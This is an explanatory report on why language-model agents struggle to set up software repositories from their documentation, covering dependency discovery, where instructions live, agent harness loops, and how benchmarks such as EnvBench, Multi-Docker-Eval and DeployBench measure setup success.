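# Why language-model agents fail to build software from repository documentation

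## What setting up a repository asks of an agent

Repository setup is the work of installing and configuring everything a software project needs to run. A repository is the project's folder of source code, documentation and configuration files, along with the history of changes to them. Anyone can download a public repository from a site such as GitHub with a single command, but the code often does not run without further setup. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for this task, cites 2023 work by Storks and colleagues in which people reproducing language-processing research found setup the hardest part and could spend several hours on it.

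Since late 2024, researchers have used agents to set up repositories. An agent is a language model that runs commands, reads the results and chooses its next action in a loop. Agents still often fail at setup, and many of the reasons are inherent to the task. No single file lists everything a project needs, and some needs show up only once the code is running.

### From source code to a running program

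A computer needs other software to run a project's source code. It needs the language runtime, which is the program that executes code in a given language, and a project usually works with only some versions of it. It also needs the packages that the project imports, which are bundles of code published by other people. A dependency is any package, library or tool that the software needs to build or run. A package manager, such as pip for Python, downloads most dependencies, along with the packages they depend on. A package's name can differ from the name used to import it. Pan, Zhang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* that a Python file containing `import docx` needs the package `python-docx`, and that `import yaml` needs `pyyaml`.

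Some packages depend on system libraries, which are installed through the operating system's package manager. *DockerizeMe* (Horton and Parnin, 2019) describes a developer who copies a short Python script that captures network traffic. The script imports Pcapy, but installing Pcapy with pip fails with a compiler error because it needs header files from a system library for packet capture. The developer then tries to install `pcap` with the operating system's package manager, but no package has that name. The library is packaged as `libpcap0.8`, which lacks the headers. They are only in `libpcap-dev`, and nothing in the script indicates that this package is needed.

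Projects in languages such as Java or C++ also need a build command, which turns the source code into something the machine can run. Many programs read some of their settings, such as a database address or a key, from environment variables. Some also need a service, a second program that must run at the same time. The Python library rq, an example in the work of Pan and colleagues, needs a running Redis database and an environment variable, `REDIS_HOST`, that holds the database's address. Most projects also come with a test suite, code that their developers wrote to check that the software works correctly, and running it is a common way to find out whether the setup works.

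An agent discovers these needs one at a time. Installing a package may expose a missing compiler, the compiler may then expose a missing system library, and the tests may turn out to need a service once they load. *EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) describes how a package that fixes the current error may also conflict with one already installed. The needs that appear last are hard to meet. Pan and colleagues examined the tests that still failed after their agent, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 in 2026, had built environments in which every test file loaded without error. Of those failures, 55.6% were of a type that mostly meant a service was not running, and another 21.9% were of a type that pointed to missing configuration.

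### Where the instructions are

A project's developers have usually written much of this down, in some files meant for people and others meant for programs.

| File | Typical name | What it usually holds |
|---|---|---|
| README | `README.md` | An introduction to the project, sometimes with installation steps |
| Contributing guide | `CONTRIBUTING.md` | How to install the project for development and run its tests |
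| Manifest | `pyproject.toml`, `package.json` | Direct dependencies and allowed versions, often including the runtime's |
| Lockfile | `poetry.lock`, `uv.lock` | The exact version of every direct and indirect dependency |
| Dockerfile | `Dockerfile` | A recipe for a complete system, including system libraries |
| Continuous-integration (CI) file | A file in `.github/workflows` | Commands that a server runs to build and test each proposed change |
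| Instruction file | `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` | Guidance for coding agents on building and changing the project |

A repository's README, CI file and manifest can each be incomplete as a guide to setup. *BootstrapAgent* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) observes that a README may explain how to use the published package but not how to set up the source code for development. A CI file may depend on passwords, caches or services that exist only on the CI server. A manifest rarely includes a command to confirm that the setup works, and it may omit a compiler or system library because the language's package manager does not handle those. An agent also can't be sure which file contains the instructions. *Beyond pip install* (Milliken, Kang and Yoo, 2024) found relevant instructions in the contributing guides of 40% of 40 popular Python projects and in the READMEs of 35%.

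The files disagree because developers wrote them at different times and for different purposes, and only some of them ever run. A wrong package name in a manifest breaks the next installation and somebody fixes it, but a wrong command in a README breaks nothing until a newcomer runs it. A CI file whose tests pass today is therefore usually better evidence than a paragraph of prose, though it only shows what works on the CI server. Conflicts can also arise when no file contains a mistake. Cheng and colleagues describe a prebuilt package that needs a newer version of glibc, the basic C library of most Linux systems, than the installer's starting system had.

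### The agent's loop

An agent meets these files through a harness, the program around the model that supplies its prompt and tools, runs its commands and decides when the run ends. The model itself only produces text. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way. Applied to repository setup, it goes like this:

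1. The harness sends the model a prompt with the task, the available tools and some facts about the machine, such as the current folder.
2. The model replies with a request to use a tool, for instance to run `cat README.md`, which prints the README.
3. The harness runs the command and collects what it printed. It can also collect the exit code, a number that a command returns when it finishes. Zero means that the command reported no error.
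4. The harness adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends everything to the model again. The model picks another command, perhaps `pip install .`, and the cycle repeats.
5. When the model replies with an ordinary message and no tool request, the run ends.

Harnesses usually add limits. One of the agents that Eliseeva and colleagues tested had only a command line as a tool and could take at most 30 rounds, with six minutes for each command. If a command printed more than 5,000 characters, the harness cut the middle of the output. Afterwards the harness collected every command that had returned exit code zero into a script, which was the agent's answer.

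Nothing in the basic cycle checks that the software works. The run ends when the model stops calling tools, which it may do too early. An exit code of zero is also weak evidence of success. With GPT-4o in early 2025, 310 of this agent's 329 scripts for Python projects finished with exit code zero, but only 22 set up the project so that a code analyser could find every import.

The prompt grows with each round, but the model can take into account only a fixed amount of text at once, called its context window. Engineers measure the window in tokens, pieces of text that are often a little shorter than a word. Bolin notes that an agent could use up the window by making hundreds of tool calls in one task. Installation commands can print a lot of text, and Anthropic warns users of its coding agent, Claude Code, that a single command with long output can take up thousands of tokens. When the window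 is nearly full, Codex and Claude Code both replace the conversation with a shorter version, and Claude Code may lose specific instructions from early in the run.

Agents commonly do this work in a container, an isolated system with its own files and installed software. If an agent breaks something there, the host computer is unharmed. A new container also has no software left over from earlier work that could hide a missing step. The usual tool, Docker, builds an image, the saved state of a system, from a Dockerfile and starts containers from that image. Horton and Parnin's Dockerfile for the network script starts from an image that contains Python 2.7.14, then installs `libpcap-dev` and the two Python packages that the script imports, copies the script in and runs it.

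### A small example: Tablib

Tablib is a Python library for reading and writing tables in formats such as Excel and CSV. Eliseeva and colleagues show how three methods, all using GPT-4o-mini, handled it. Tablib's README gives no installation steps, and the repository has no `setup.py`, the installation script of many older Python projects. The useful information is in the manifest, `pyproject.toml`, which requires Python 3.9 or later and defines optional groups of packages for different file formats.

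The agent with the command line read the manifest, found the version requirement and installed the project with all its optional packages. A single request to the model, with the README and configuration files in the prompt, produced a script that ran without errors under Python 3.13.1 but missed the optional packages. The third method was an adapted version of Installamatic, the agent that Milliken and colleagues built. It explored the repository and then wrote its script in one go, with no chance to repair it. The script used Python 3.8.18 and tried to install the dependencies through apt, the operating system's package manager, which made it stop with exit code 100. Even with the apt command corrected, pip would still have refused to install the project, because the manifest excludes Python 3.8.18.

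The required Python version is in the manifest, on the `requires-python` line. PyPI's *tablib 3.8.0*, the library's page in the public index of Python packages, shows the same requirement. Python 3.8 was once a correct choice. An older copy of Tablib's *pyproject.toml* has `>=3.8` on that line, and Knoblich (2024), updating the library for the FreeBSD operating system, recorded that release 3.7.0 had dropped Python 3.8. Eliseeva and colleagues do not trace the source of the choice of 3.8.18, but the model may have learned it from older material. They do suspect, from Installamatic's low scores in general, that its prompts steer the model towards prose documents, and Tablib's README does not give the required Python version.

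The README does link to a documentation website, which would have helped only in part. Tablib's *Installation* page recommends `pip install tablib`, which fetches the published release instead of installing from a downloaded repository. For people who have the source code, it gives `python setup.py install`, but Eliseeva and colleagues found no `setup.py`. The instruction looks stale, meaning that it was once correct but stayed in the document after the code changed. The page also lists 3.9 as the latest release of Tablib, which a hasty reader could mistake for a Python version. Tablib's *Development* page is more useful for setting up the source, because it gives `tox` as the command that runs the tests. It also mentions that GitHub Actions, a CI service, tests every proposed change, so an agent could check the manifest against the project's CI configuration.

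### From fixed rules to agents

Programs that infer dependencies by fixed rules are about a decade older than setup agents. Pipreqs, from the mid-2010s, scans a Python project's import statements and writes a list of packages to install. To build DockerizeMe, Horton and Parnin tried installing 10,000 popular Python packages and recorded which modules each one provided and which missing packages appeared in the error messages. They also searched public projects for packages that tend to occur together, such as a Python package and the system library it needs. DockerizeMe looks up a new script's imports in this data and writes a Dockerfile that installs the packages in a workable order. It removed the import errors from 892 of 2,891 short scripts on which an earlier method had failed.

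Both tools draw up their list once and cannot revise it when an installation fails. The effect shows in results that Pan and colleagues reported in September 2026 for pipreqs and Claude Code (running DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731) on the same 200 Python repositories. A setup counted as a success if pytest, a program that runs Python tests, could load the test suite in a freshly built image. Claude Code succeeded on 71.5% of the repositories and pipreqs on 10.0%. The comparison puts pipreqs at a disadvantage, because Pan and colleagues favoured repositories that need more than routine installation, and they installed its list with a fixed recipe that had no step for adding system libraries. Fixed rules do somewhat better on less selectively chosen projects, where simple scripts by Eliseeva and colleagues set up 62 of 391 Python projects and 309 of 977 Java and Kotlin projects.

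Language-model agents for setting up repositories appeared in December 2024, when Milliken and colleagues released Installamatic, and Bouzenia and Pradel released ExecutionAgent. Eliseeva and colleagues, writing a few months later, knew of no other work devoted to setup alone.

The field has grown quickly since then, partly because coding agents now test their changes by running the code, which requires a working setup. Scientists have a similar interest, since a published result is hard to check if nobody can rebuild the software behind it. The largest demand comes from training models with reinforcement learning, where a model attempts programming tasks and receives a reward when its solution passes the tests. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model needs a stable environment to learn from the code and not from setup errors. *MEnvAgent* (Guo, Wu and colleagues,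 2026) accepts an environment only if the tests fail on the buggy code and pass once the fix is in.

Developers need thousands of such environments. The OpenSWE collection in *daVinci-Env* (2026) has 45,320, from more than 12,800 repositories. *GLM-5* (2026) describes building over 10,000 in nine programming languages, and *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) reports about 800,000 training tasks with runnable environments. Nobody could set up that many by hand, so agents increasingly do it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Beam's developers had agents turn changes from public repositories into training tasks, each with a container image, a reference solution and a program to check the answer. The developers then reran the tasks under the training system's resource limits and isolation to make sure that what the agents had built still worked there.

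## How success is measured and how often agents succeed

An agent's success rate at repository setup depends heavily on the test used to decide whether a setup works. Some benchmarks accept a setup once the installation commands finish without an error. Others run an experiment from a published paper and look for its results. Software that installs cleanly may still be unable to run that experiment.

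### Success checks from weak to strong

The weakest common check is whether the installation command or container image build finishes without an error. It catches a misspelt package name or a failed compilation, but it can't show that everything the project needs was installed. Cheng and colleagues note that an image may build and start with the wrong version of a dependency, or without a program or environment variable the project needs. They therefore wrote 2,108 smaller checks for 54 repositories, such as whether a tool is present or a test command runs. Their combined score multiplies the share of images that build and run by how well those images do on the smaller checks. Codex produced 28 images that ran with GPT-4.1-mini and 21 with the larger GPT-4.1, but its combined score was lower with GPT-4.1-mini (22.3% against 26.2%) because those images lacked more of what the projects needed.

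A stronger check looks for missing imports without running the code. EnvBench does this for Python with the static analyser pyright, which reports every import that it cannot match to an installed package. A setup passes if pyright reports none. The check is quick enough for hundreds of repositories, but Eliseeva and colleagues accept that it misses problems that appear only when the code runs. For instance, an installed package may crash as it loads because its compiled parts need a different version of another package. The check can also be too strict. It covers the whole codebase, so a working setup can fail because of one missing package that only an optional feature uses.

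Importing the packages in a running program exposes such crashes only in the parts that the import loads. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchEnvBench*, give the example of Sapiens, a Meta research repository whose training code uses the computer-vision package mmcv. `import mmcv` can succeed without `mmcv._ext`, a compiled part of the package that training needs. Two agents left that part out, and in both setups the training code failed as soon as it tried to load `mmcv._ext`.

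According to *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Repo2Run, a 2025 setup agent for Python, counts a setup as successful when its image builds and pytest collects the tests without errors. During collection, pytest loads every test file and lists the tests in it. Loading these files imports much of the project, so a missing package usually causes an error. A missing database or a wrong setting can go unnoticed because no tests run. Services and configuration caused most of the failures that Pan and colleagues found after collection had succeeded.

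Running the tests is a stronger check, but benchmarks differ in how many must pass. Installamatic required only one passing test, according to Eliseeva and colleagues, while ExecutionAgent's developers compared the numbers of passing, failing and skipped tests with the project's own CI logs. This comparison is useful because some tests fail due to bugs in the project, so requiring every test to pass would reject good setups. Like MEnvAgent, *Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) requires the tests to fail on the buggy code and pass after the fix, which rules out tests that pass whatever the code does. Tests can still pass when the setup is faulty. Cheng and colleagues note that a test suite may silently skip tests when an optional dependency is missing. Tests also often use mocks, simple stand-ins for real components, so they may never use the broken part of the setup.

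People mostly install a program to use it, so another check is whether its documented commands work. Li and colleagues checked this on 24 C and C++ projects. Their agent, HerAgent, running GPT-5, installed 23 of them, ran a test command on 20 and started the main program of 17. These figures are generous because one successful command is enough at each level and printing a version number counts as a test, so a program that starts may still fail when someone uses its other features.

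The strongest check is to run an experiment and examine its output. This tests everything from the system libraries to the final result, but only for the code the experiment uses. It also takes a lot of work, since somebody has to get the software working first, pick a short enough experiment and write a program to judge the result.

ResearchEnvBench shows how success rates can fall when the same setups face several of these checks. Its 44 repositories contain machine-learning research code from 2024 or later, and nearly all can use a GPU, a processor that does many calculations in parallel. In March 2026, Wang and colleagues tested Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex, Claude Code with GLM-4.7 and with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and an agent called NexAU with a version of DeepSeek-V3.1. Depending on the agent, the installed machine-learning framework could access the GPU in 79.5% to 93.2% of repositories. Excluding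 repositories that don't support each mode, the project's own code ran on one GPU in 41.9% to 48.8% and on several GPUs in 34.4% to 37.5%. Codex left the fewest missing imports by pyright's count but had the lowest success rate for GPU access.

### EnvBench and the scores of 2025

EnvBench, released in March 2025, is the source of some often-quoted low scores. It contains 329 Python repositories and 665 in Java or Kotlin, languages that run on the Java virtual machine (JVM). A Python repository counted as set up if it had no missing imports, and a JVM repository if it compiled. The best method, a command-line agent running GPT-4o, set up 6.69% of the Python repositories and 29.47% of the JVM ones. With a single request and no chance to run commands, GPT-4o set up 5.47% and 8.57%. Because the success checks differed, these results don't show that Python repositories are harder to set up.

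The scores are also low in large part because of how Eliseeva and colleagues chose the repositories. They removed the 62 Python and 309 JVM projects that their simple scripts could set up. If the best agent had set up all of those projects too, its success rates would have been about 21% for Python and 52% for the JVM languages. They also excluded repositories with Docker files, partly because these can make setup too easy, and repositories that hold several projects.

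By February 2026, results on the pyright check were much better. HerAgent with GPT-5 passed it on 42 of 96 EnvBench repositories, with a single attempt at each. The newer model was only part of the reason, since GPT-5 without an agent loop passed on 9 of the 96, even with five attempts at each.

### Tools' own signals and independent checks

Setup tools usually come with their own test of success, and these tests let many broken setups through. In May 2026, *SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared such tests with a stricter check on 100 Python repositories from EnvBench. ExecutionAgent, Repo2Run and EnvBench's own agent each tried to set up the repositories, using the model Qwen3.5-plus and a limit of one hour per repository. Two other agents then examined each finished setup. A "prosecutor" imported the main dependencies, ran the tests, tried some of the README's commands and listed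 any faults. A "judge" ran one or two commands to check each reported fault, and dismissed faults that came from optional packages or from outside the setup. A setup failed if any reported fault remained.

Success rates based on the tools' own signals, such as a finished image build or an exit code of zero, were 23 to 52 percentage points higher than the share of setups that passed this examination. The gap was widest with EnvBench's agent, where 90% of the repositories passed pyright but only 38% passed when the prosecutor tried to import the dependencies inside the container.

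The exact size of the gap is uncertain. A language model gave the verdict, and the prosecutor had instructions to accuse when in doubt. Zhou and colleagues also designed the evaluation alongside their own setup agent, SetupX, which came first with 92%, ahead of Claude Code with 73%. The 90% figure for pyright is also surprisingly high, because three months earlier HerAgent had passed the same kind of check on fewer than half of its EnvBench repositories. Zhou and colleagues kept only repositories with tests and rated 44 of the 100 as low difficulty, which may partly explain the high figure.

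Multi-Docker-Eval supports the same conclusion without relying on a language model's verdict. It has 334 tasks from 40 repositories in nine programming languages, and an agent can either submit a setup or end without one. In December 2025, Fu and colleagues reported that a harness called RepoLaunch submitted a setup for 22.4% of tasks on average across models, and only 8.9% of tasks passed. In the October 2026 tests in *Speculative Forking* (Shi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the newer GPT-5.5 with the same harness submitted a setup for 62.3% of tasks and passed 23.4%. In both studies, only about two in five of RepoLaunch's submissions worked. Another harness, SWE-Builder, has agents that run the tests and repair failures before submitting, and about two thirds of its submissions worked in the 2025 runs.

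### DeployBench

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, June 2026) probably has the strongest published check. The benchmark's 51 tasks use software from papers published between 2008 and 2025. About half come from AI and machine learning, and the rest from computer systems and other sciences.

In each task, the agent receives a paper, its code repository and a new virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The machine has none of the software the task needs, not even GPU drivers, and the agent may not use Docker. Twenty-two tasks require GPUs. Five others require the agent to build and start a custom version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which is impossible in an ordinary container because containers share their host's kernel. Ten tasks use software from 2011 to 2018, which often needs repairs before it works with current compilers and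 libraries.

After the agent finishes, a hidden verifier runs a shortened version of an experiment from the paper. It first searches the log for general failures, such as a missing dependency, a compilation error or a crash. If there are none, it runs a check written for that task to look for the expected results. One task uses the code for AdaLoRA, a method that adapts a language model to a new job by training a small number of added parameters. The verifier trains a real model on 64 examples for three steps, then looks for new output files, including one that only AdaLoRA's central component writes. An environment that can only import the AdaLoRA package fails. Wang and colleagues wrote a reference setup for each of the 51 DeployBench tasks, and all of them passed, so every task can be completed.

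All five models in the test used OpenHands, an open-source harness. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 51.0% of the tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 47.1%. Gemini-3.1-Pro managed 27.5%, while the two weakest models, Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4-Mini, passed 11.8% and 7.8%. GPT-5.3-Codex passed just two more tasks than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It did better on AI tasks, passing 52.0% against 32.0%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better on computer systems tasks, passing 63.2% against 52.6%. All five models failed the same 19 tasks.

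The models failed in 181 runs. The search for general failures caught 82 of these: 45 crashes, 32 dependency errors and 5 compilation errors. The other 99, or 54.7%, failed only the check written for the task. Without that check, the success rate across all models would have appeared to be 68% instead of 29%.

Some of those 99 setups may have worked for a different use of the same code, since the agents never saw the verifier and their prompt told them to install the software and run a simple test. Limits on time and steps also prevented some successes. The agents had between 10 and 60 minutes, depending on the task, and 79 of the 181 failed runs ended at a limit. In the other 102, the agent stopped on its own.

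### Scores side by side

Scores vary widely with the harness, even when the tasks and the success check stay the same. Shi and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in four harnesses on Multi-Docker-Eval. It passed 23.4% of tasks in RepoLaunch, 32.3% in SWE-Builder, 46.4% in MEnvAgent and 58.4% in SpecBuild, their own system, which tries several ways of setting up a repository in parallel. Scores also vary with the model. In SpecBuild, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 30.8% and MiMo-V2.5-Pro passed 38.0%.

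Multi-Docker-Eval also measures more than setup, because the agent has to write the script that tests the fix. Fu and colleagues broke down the failures of SWE-Builder, which passed 30.6% of tasks on average across models. The image did not build in 36.1% of tasks and lacked a test dependency in another 2.6%. The remaining 30.8% failed because the test script was missing, did not run or passed on code that still had the bug. SWE-Builder therefore probably set up more repositories correctly than its score suggests.

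*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, September 2026) tests some of the newest models in this research, but on a related task. The agent has to write or repair the configuration that puts an application into service, often with several programs that must work together. Ding and colleagues wrote the applications themselves, and each task states what the finished system must do, so the agent doesn't have to work that out from a README. The benchmark rebuilds each submission from scratch and checks whether it builds, becomes ready for use, behaves correctly and meets the stated requirements. Seven models, all in the same simple harness, passed between 52.9% and 75.0% of the 136 tasks. Of the 313 failed submissions, 52 didn't build, 110 built but never became stably ready, and the rest behaved incorrectly or didn't meet the requirements.

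A program can also pass success checks without understanding the application, as happened with the first version of FDE-Bench. The task descriptions contained 58 of the 61 values that the hidden checks looked for, so a simple program that copied the description into configuration files solved the trial tasks. Ding and colleagues discarded those results, rewrote the descriptions, and now reject any task that the copying program can solve.

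The table lists the best score on each benchmark, with the model and harness that achieved it.

| Benchmark | Date of score | Success check | Best score | Model and harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvBench, Python part, by Eliseeva and colleagues | March 2025 | No missing imports in static analysis | 6.7% | GPT-4o, command-line agent |
| EnvBench, JVM part, by Eliseeva and colleagues | March 2025 | Project compiles | 29.5% | GPT-4o, command-line agent |
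| Multi-Docker-Eval, run by Fu and colleagues | December 2025 | Tests fail before a fix and pass after it | 37.7% | DeepSeek-v3.1, SWE-Builder |
| Multi-Docker-Eval, run by Shi and colleagues | October 2026 | Tests fail before a fix and pass after it | 58.4% | GPT-5.5, SpecBuild |
| ResearchEnvBench, by Wang and colleagues | March 2026 | Project's code runs on one GPU | 48.8% | GLM-4.7 in Claude Code, level with DeepSeek-V3.1-Nex-N1 in NexAU |
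| 100 EnvBench repositories, chosen by Zhou and colleagues | May 2026 | Language-model judge upholds no fault | 92% | Qwen3.5-plus, SetupX |
| DeployBench, by Wang and colleagues | June 2026 | Experiment from the paper gives the expected output | 51.0% | GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenHands |
| FDE-Bench, by Ding and colleagues (deployment) | September 2026 | Rebuilt system works and meets its requirements | 75.0% | Gemini-3.6-Flash, four-tool harness |
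| 54 repositories, chosen by Cheng and colleagues | November 2026 | Image builds and runs | 90.7% | Claude Opus 4, EnvAgent |

The rows don't form a trend, because almost everything differs between them. Zhou and colleagues drew their 100 repositories from the same Python collection used in the first row, but they kept only projects with tests and judged the setups by a different check. In the last row, success (90.7%) requires only an image that builds and runs, a much easier requirement than DeployBench's experiments. Cheng and colleagues' EnvBench is unrelated to the 2025 benchmark of the same name.

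A paper's date can also be a poor guide to the age of the models it tested. Cheng and colleagues published in November 2026 but used older, cheaper models so that a strong model would not hide the weaknesses of a harness. Equal success rates may not be comparable either. Chen and colleagues report that their agent EnvPilot had a success rate of 75% on 112 tasks in nine languages, which equals the best result on FDE-Bench. They used open-source models, and a language model judged whether each setup had succeeded from the record of its test run.

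Differences in the number of attempts make older comparisons unreliable too. Installamatic's published result was 21 out of 40 repositories with ten attempts allowed at each, while HerAgent reached 34 out of 40 with three. Most recent benchmarks have few tasks, and agents often get only one run at each. On FDE-Bench, Gemini-3.6-Flash scored 75.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 67.1% to 81.5%, and its lead over Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 72.8%, could easily be due to chance.

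Two teams can get conflicting results from the same harness on the same benchmark. SWE-Builder passed 37.7% of Multi-Docker-Eval's tasks with DeepSeek-v3.1 when Fu and colleagues ran it in 2025, but only 32.3% with the much newer GPT-5.5 when Shi and colleagues ran it in 2026. Models are unlikely to have become worse at setup in between, but the teams may have used different time limits or other settings. A fair comparison needs one team to run all the models under the same conditions.

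None of these papers gives a score for the leading models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Results from Terminal-Bench, a popular benchmark of command-line work, would not show how well these models set up repositories, because it mixes setup with many other kinds of task. The scores in the table therefore do not show the limits of current models. Ten FDE-Bench tasks were solved by none of the seven models in the main comparison, but Claude Opus 5 solved four of them in a separate trial on earlier versions of the tasks.

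## Missing and scattered installation instructions

To set up a repository, an agent must first find out what to install and which commands to run. It usually lists the repository's files, picks those likely to contain instructions, reads them, extracts the commands and combines them into one recipe. The agent can lose information at each step, and some of what it needs may not be in any file.

### From a list of files to one recipe

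*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version of this process. The team needed working setups for thousands of Python repositories to build a collection of programming tasks, and used the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to write them. The model follows a fixed series of requests instead of choosing its own actions. It first receives a list of file names and picks up to ten that look useful for installation or testing. A program joins these files and keeps the first 100,000 characters. The model uses this text to write a recipe with the Python version, packages, install command and test command. If the recipe fails, the model receives the error log and writes a corrected one.

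Choosing files by name can miss instructions in files whose names don't suggest they contain any. Badertdinov and colleagues also asked the model to prefer files in the top-level folder, and their list of files to look for doesn't include CI files. Cutting the text at 100,000 characters can remove whole documents if the earlier ones are long. Extraction may drop a command's context, such as the folder it should run in or whether it is for users or developers. When the files disagree, the model has to pick one answer.

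One of the recipes that Badertdinov and colleagues published shows the merging step. They don't name the repository, but the test file is `test_bugbear.py`, which suggests it is flake8-bugbear, a tool that looks for likely bugs in Python code.

| Part of the recipe | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Python version | 3.9 | `setup.py` requires 3.6 or later, and both it and `README.rst` indicate support for 3.6 to 3.10 |
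| Install command | `pip install -e .[dev]` | `README.rst` and `DEVELOPMENT.md` describe installation with pip |
| Extra packages | coverage, hypothesis, hypothesmith, pre-commit | `DEVELOPMENT.md` |
| Test command | `pytest tests/test_bugbear.py` | Adapted from `coverage run tests/test_bugbear.py` in `README.rst` and `DEVELOPMENT.md` |
| Test program | pytest | The model added it, because the project does not list it |

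No single file contains the whole recipe, and the model guessed some of it. The model chose Python 3.9 as a "safe middle-ground", although the middle of the supported range is 3.8. The example recipe in its prompt has the same Python version and install command, so the model may have copied them. It also replaced the project's test command with one that needs an additional package. These may all be reasonable choices, but the finished recipe doesn't record which values came from a file and which the model guessed. BootstrapAgent (Fu et al., 2026) stores the source of each command, which makes a wrong guess easier to trace.

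The process produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. Badertdinov and colleagues also tried it on 18 tasks, each from a different repository, that people had already set up by hand. It set up 6 of them with one recipe per task, 8 with three and 9 with ten. Some failures occurred because their program could not read unusual test output, but the small gain from seven more recipes suggests that most of the others were not due to chance. An agent that could run commands as it worked set up 8 of the tasks in a single trial, but at a much higher cost.

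### What the documentation leaves out

Installamatic, a 2024 agent by Milliken and colleagues that ran GPT-4o-mini, searched more gradually. It started with the names in the top-level folder and could list other folders, check whether a file existed or open one. When it opened a document with headings, it saw only the headings and had to request each section separately. This kept irrelevant text out of the prompt, but the agent could miss a command under an unexpected heading. After recording the documents that seemed relevant, it summarised them, wrote a Dockerfile and made up to two repairs.

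In the 40 Python projects tested, Milliken and colleagues found relevant instructions at 29 different file paths. The projects needed 31 different combinations of installation and testing methods. Installamatic found no relevant documents in 11 repositories, although only six repositories lacked them.

Installamatic set up 21 repositories at least once in ten attempts each, but across all the repositories tested, an average of only 28.8% of attempts succeeded. To measure how much the search for documentation mattered, Milliken and colleagues skipped it and gave the agent every relevant document. The average rose to 34.7% on the 34 repositories that had such documents. The gain from skipping the search is probably smaller than this difference, because the 28.8% also counts repositories without documentation, only one of which the agent installed. The agent never installed 13 of the 34 repositories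 with either method.

The most common cause of failure was a required setup command or argument missing from the documentation. For the chatbot library NoneBot2, the agent had to add `--all-extras` to the install command because the tests use optional packages. For Qlib, a finance library, it had to run the tests from inside the test folder and skip the slow ones to finish within the experiment's 30-minute limit, which no project could be expected to document. Success rates were higher for projects with more complete documentation. Milliken and colleagues measured completeness as the share of lines in a working Dockerfile that also appeared in the project's documents.

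A README written for a package's users can also mislead an agent. Installamatic followed the user instructions in the README of FastAPI, a web framework, instead of installing the development dependencies from `requirements.txt`. As a result, pytest was missing and the tests could not start. A human developer would probably have noticed that the section was for users.

These results are from an old, small model. In May 2026, Fu and colleagues reported that BootstrapAgent, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash-2026-04-25, set up 38 of the same 40 repositories. Their success check was different, requiring the setup, some diagnostic commands and a short verification command chosen by the system to all succeed in a new container. Still, the result suggests a good agent can make up for many gaps in the documentation, partly by trying commands and learning from the errors. Finding the right files still mattered.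 Without its usual stage of collecting evidence from READMEs, manifests, lockfiles and CI files before planning, BootstrapAgent's success rate on these repositories fell from 95% to 70%.

### Why CI files are often better guides than prose

Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev (2025), in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks*, measured how much different kinds of file contribute to setting up a project. Their system, SetupAgent, reads the required Python version from the manifest or `setup.py` if either file gives it. It then collects READMEs, contributing guides, CI files and linked web pages, drops those with nothing about installation or testing, and asks a model to extract the commands. It runs the commands in a new container and revises them up to a fixed limit. A setup counts as successful if at least 95% of the project's tests pass.

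SetupAgent set up 44 of 154 Python applications using all its sources, 33 using only CI files, and 15 using only text files. When it had all its sources but could not revise its commands after an error, it set up only 11, so even good sources rarely gave it commands that worked on the first attempt.

CI files probably did so well because a CI server starts each run from a fresh system, so the file must list, in order, every step that the server's standard software doesn't cover. A README's author can leave out a step they did long ago and forgot. The success check also favoured CI files, since it needed a working test command and most CI files exist to run tests. SetupAgent still set up 11 more projects with all its sources than with CI files alone, so the text files were useful too.

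A CI file can mislead an agent because it may not list the compilers and tools that come installed on GitHub's servers, which a bare container may lack. Some steps call a ready-made action instead of a shell command, so the agent has to work out equivalent commands. Others run the same tests with several versions of Python. BootstrapAgent marks steps that depend on passwords or outside services and does not use them to verify a setup. This avoids pointless failures, but a verified setup may be unable to run some of the project's tests.

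Vergopoulos and colleagues inspected five of SetupAgent's failures by hand. In four, finding the instructions required following two or more web links. In three, the only documented way to test the application was to run Docker containers, which SetupAgent could not do. Two projects used makefiles, which split the work into named steps that refer to one another. In one case, the agent chose the wrong requirements file and then started adding missing test packages one at a time.

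### Build instructions for C and C++

C and C++ have no standard manifest like Python's `pyproject.toml`, so an agent depends more on the developers' written instructions. *Build-Bench* (Zhang, Bajaj et al., 2025) drew 385 C and C++ repositories at random from GitHub, after removing coursework and projects with fewer than 50 stars. Twelve graduate students tried to build them, and the 148 they managed to build became the benchmark. About a third of these contained no build instructions, including 39 whose instructions were only outside the repository, for example on a website, and 12 that had none at all. The share in the original sample may be higher, since people also find projects without instructions harder to build.

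Zhang and colleagues' own system, OSS-Build-Agent, begins with the README. A model extracts any build instructions and decides whether they are sufficient. If they aren't, it chooses up to three links to other files or web pages, reads them and decides again, for at most three rounds. One agent then writes a full sequence of build commands, and another runs it in a container and returns the output so that the first can correct the errors.

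This search starts with documentation because Zhang and colleagues consider build scripts, such as makefiles, too long and noisy to be good guides. They found that a competing system, CompileAgent, often opened a makefile first and then stopped looking for written instructions. With GPT-4o, OSS-Build-Agent reached the right source in 73.8% of repositories, compared with 46.2% for CompileAgent. SetupAgent's results are consistent with this, because a makefile mainly describes how to compile the code, while a CI file usually also has the commands that install the compiler and libraries beforehand.

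Models still had difficulty searching websites. Of 18 repositories whose instructions were on an external page, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model, found the right page for 27.8%, and GPT-4o found it for 5.6%.

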